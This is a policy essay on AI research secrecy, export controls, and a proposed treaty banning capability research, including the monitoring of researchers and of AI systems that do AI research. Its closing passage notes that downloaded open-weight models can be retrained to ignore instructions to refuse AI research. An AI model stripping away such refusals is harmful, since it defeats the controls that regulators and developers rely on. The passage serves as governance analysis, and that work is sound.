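By 2023 OpenAI was withholding methods as well as weights. Its technical report on GPT-4, published that March, gave no details of the model's size, design, training method or compute, and cited both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, mainly to protect its lead.

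Chinese developers publish more. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), most of the leading ones keep their training data and training code private but release their models' weights and designs, which wins them users and trust abroad. Outsiders can run and modify these models but cannot repeat the training.

Competition seems to explain most of the pattern. American companies stopped publishing what gave them an advantage, and Chinese companies publish where it helps them catch up. Profit and safety can both be reasons to keep the same method secret, since one that halves the cost of training is both valuable and relevant to safety. But a company that keeps secrets for profit will publish or sell them when that pays better, and it has no reason to stop looking for more such methods.

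Commercial secrecy may not last long either. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it was trained. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its method. That four-month delay is much shorter than the one GCHQ achieved with public-key encryption. OpenAI said that DeepSeek may have learned partly from the output of OpenAI's models, so R1 may not be purely a rediscovery, but keeping the method secret still didn't stop a capable rival.

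### Guarding methods against theft

A training method, unlike a model's weights, may fit on a page or in an employee's memory, so a company can't protect it just by securing its computers. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the American government should take responsibility for AI companies' security instead of leaving it to them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the protection of "algorithmic secrets" among the measures that could support a halt to AI development. Barnett et al. judge that this protection would take significant effort to put into practice.

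The most detailed rule so far is a draft that two Chinese ministries proposed on 16 October 2026, which would require licences for exporting the core technology of leading models. It covers weights, source code, unpublished designs and methods for making training or use more efficient. A model falls under the rule if its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP, if it has at least two trillion weights, or if it ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the training threshold and that only four exceed the size threshold. The ranking test could cover many more.

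The draft exempts whatever is already public, so it gives companies a reason to publish before the final rule takes effect. A duty to register exports came with the draft and applied immediately. It includes some exports made without a contract, so it might cover the release of an open model. If the ministries refused licences for open releases, the rule would slow the spread of Chinese methods and of the strongest open models, but it wouldn't slow research inside China.

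American export law treats a method differently depending on whether its discoverers intend to publish it. In 1985 the Reagan administration issued a directive to leave fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as unrestricted as possible. If national security requires secrecy for federally funded university research, the government is supposed to classify it. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains how the export rules follow the same principle. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner normally counts as an export, even inside the United States, and may need a licence. Technology that arises from fundamental research is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or security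 reasons.

An AI company that keeps a method secret can't rely on the export-control exemption for open research. A professor who found the same method could discuss it with colleagues from almost any country and then publish it. The exemption protects open science, but it also means that export controls can restrict only research that someone already wants to keep secret.

The exemption's wording hadn't changed by March 2026, but Mayer Brown describes growing pressure on the principle behind it. A bill introduced in 2025 would deny federal money for fundamental research done jointly with Chinese universities that support their country's military. Another proposal would have had universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left their jobs, but Congress left it out of a defence bill. Both proposals are about collaboration with China, so neither would do much about a method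 that anyone can read online.

Guarding methods also means deciding whom to employ. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to foreigners inside the United States, so the company had to cut off its foreign staff from the models until the end of the month. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models at all American laboratories, but dropped the idea after companies objected. The article recommends vetting people by risk instead. Concern about employees is reasonable, since Klaus Fuchs and A. Q. Khan learned their secrets at work. But under a ban by nationality, the laboratories would lose many of their researchers, some of whom might continue the same work in another country.

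### A draft treaty that would forbid research

In November 2025, four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed plan for a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want governments to prevent its creation until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its technical body's decisions.

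The agreement would limit compute as follows.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first |
| Any other training | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Keeping chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

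These limits are low enough that training DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. A group with 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The agreement would also restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs;
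- ways to spread a training run over many sites or otherwise evade the limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the restrictions immediately, for up to 30 days.

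Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and receive reports from people who accidentally discovered something forbidden. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to do restricted work or something close to it, monitor where those researchers were employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might also consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

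### Why its authors want a research ban

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they propose it because better methods would otherwise weaken the limits on compute. They assume that the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They also worry about sudden advances, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly matter.

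The danger is clearest for chips that nobody would inspect. Suppose again that a dangerous model needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Sixteen H100s do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so they could train the model within a year once the requirement had fallen a thousandfold. If the requirement fell threefold each year, that would take about 6.3 years, and one more advance as large as the transformer would shorten that by 1.8 years. The training run would still be illegal, but no inspector would see it. Scher and colleagues fear that governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

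### Finding forbidden ideas

Because researchers can work out a new training method with a notebook and a few chips, Scher and colleagues propose monitoring people as well as machines. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of the field. Officials could regularly interview the few hundred, but not everyone who might have a useful idea, and Scher and colleagues accept that a small team with ordinary computers might escape notice.

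The approved list of techniques is a more promising way to check compliance. Inspectors would read the code for every training run above 10²² FLOP and allow only methods on the list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. This works because a training method does little harm until someone uses it on many chips. But a government could let its scientists accumulate new methods in secret and use none of them until it left the agreement. Its rivals would then have less warning from the compute limits than they expected.

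Inspections prompted by suspicion would help less than they seem to, because every member of the governing council, at first just the United States and China, would have to consent. Either country could therefore block a search of its own laboratories, leaving the other to rely on spies and whistleblowers.

A ban could slow research even if it didn't stop everyone. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Research would be most likely to continue in secret state programmes, where a few people would have to rediscover things without help from the rest of the field.

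### Deciding what to forbid

The exemption for research on particular uses would be hard to apply. The Google team that invented the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. A regulator could easily have classed the work as harmless translation research, yet the transformer became the basis of almost every leading model. The draft forbids research that would advance general abilities, but often nobody knows whether a method will do that until others have tried it on other problems.

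Safety research poses a similar problem. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers began partly as a way of making AI do what its users want. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method made the model both better behaved and more useful. Under the draft agreement, the technical body could defensibly permit such work, prohibit it or allow it under supervision.

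The agreement is supposed to last until safety research succeeds, so its effect on that research matters. Scientists could keep studying existing models, and the technical body could authorise larger training runs for safety tests. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in systems more capable than today's. If they are right, a halt gives researchers more time but keeps them from observing some of the problems they most need to solve. A ban reduces risk only if safety research advances faster relative to general AI progress than it would have without the ban.

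### Surveillance, speech and lost benefits

Monitoring researchers' jobs and letting foreign officials question them would be a serious intrusion, especially in a country without independent courts. Monitoring their computers, an option Barnett and colleagues list, would be even more intrusive. Scher and colleagues think narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries could limit abuse. They also answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive soon. If it isn't, governments would have gained new powers over scientists while adding very little safety.

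In the United States, the ban on teaching and publishing would also face First Amendment challenges. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the courts never settled whether the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons is constitutional. In the encryption cases, two appeals courts treated source code as protected speech. Scher and colleagues suggest using existing laws, including export controls and patent secrecy orders. But export controls exempt fundamental research, and secrecy orders reach only people who apply for patents, so Congress would probably have to write a new law. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to defend in court because it restricts the use of chips rather than speech. The government could also attach conditions to its grants, though private companies fund much of the most advanced work.

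The losses would be larger than the list of exemptions suggests. People could keep using existing models, and drug researchers could build specialised ones, but nobody could improve the general models that programmers, teachers and scientists now use. With better chips banned, AI would cost more and use more electricity than it otherwise would. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, or doubts that a ban would hold, could reasonably reject them.

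### Whether limits on hardware would be enough

Four months before the draft agreement, three of the same four people gave a research ban less weight in one plan. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Countries could check compliance fairly easily because chip factories are few, expensive and conspicuous. They call restrictions on research into better methods "helpful extensions" that might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. The moratorium would have to start early, since they expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

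They don't say this about every plan. In another, governments act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm, and they then also ban research into better methods. They seem to think research matters less when there are fewer chips. That is plausible for a few years but harder to believe for decades. If the compute required kept falling threefold a year, a fixed stock of chips would be about 59,000 times as effective after ten years. A moratorium could last for decades only if research slowed sharply once researchers stopped getting new chips. Studies of past progress suggest it would slow somewhat, but not that it would nearly stop.

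A moratorium on chips would also do more economic damage than the draft agreement, which lets factories keep producing. Governments therefore have to choose between a stricter limit on hardware, which is relatively easy to verify, and a looser limit combined with a research ban that is much harder to verify.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do part of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

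Both companies did their own measuring, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much the models had done. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI still needed human help. Kirgis and colleagues ran an outside test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which AI systems worked on unpublished research questions in two case studies. The systems did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Even when AI leads a quarter of the work, research doesn't necessarily go a quarter faster, because the remaining human work may slow it down.

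Even so, these systems change the comparison between restricting research and restricting development. An AI researcher, unlike a human one, runs on chips, and it needs more chips to test its ideas. If AI systems did most of the research, a limit on the total number of chips would also limit the number of researchers. The same data centre would produce knowledge and turn it into a working model, often in one automated process, so a rule about its chips would restrict both research and development.

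The draft agreement would catch little of this, because it lets people keep running existing models. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought those models weren't obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much, but the companies' figures for 2026 make that assumption doubtful. Scher and colleagues also say it's much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. Training needs fast connections between chips, so inspectors could prevent it by allowing only slow ones. But slow connections wouldn't reveal whether a running model was writing advertisements or inventing a better training method. To find out, someone would have to examine the model's work, including what it did for private customers.

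Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers could instruct their models to refuse to help with AI research, and they see no technical obstacle to this. That could work for models that a company runs on its own computers. But people who have downloaded a model's weights can train it to ignore such instructions, and the draft agreement allows 16 uninspected H100s, which would be enough to run many open models. A large automated laboratory would still need far more chips, so inspectors could find it. Unless they could also tell what its models were working on, they would have to limit useful work along with the research.
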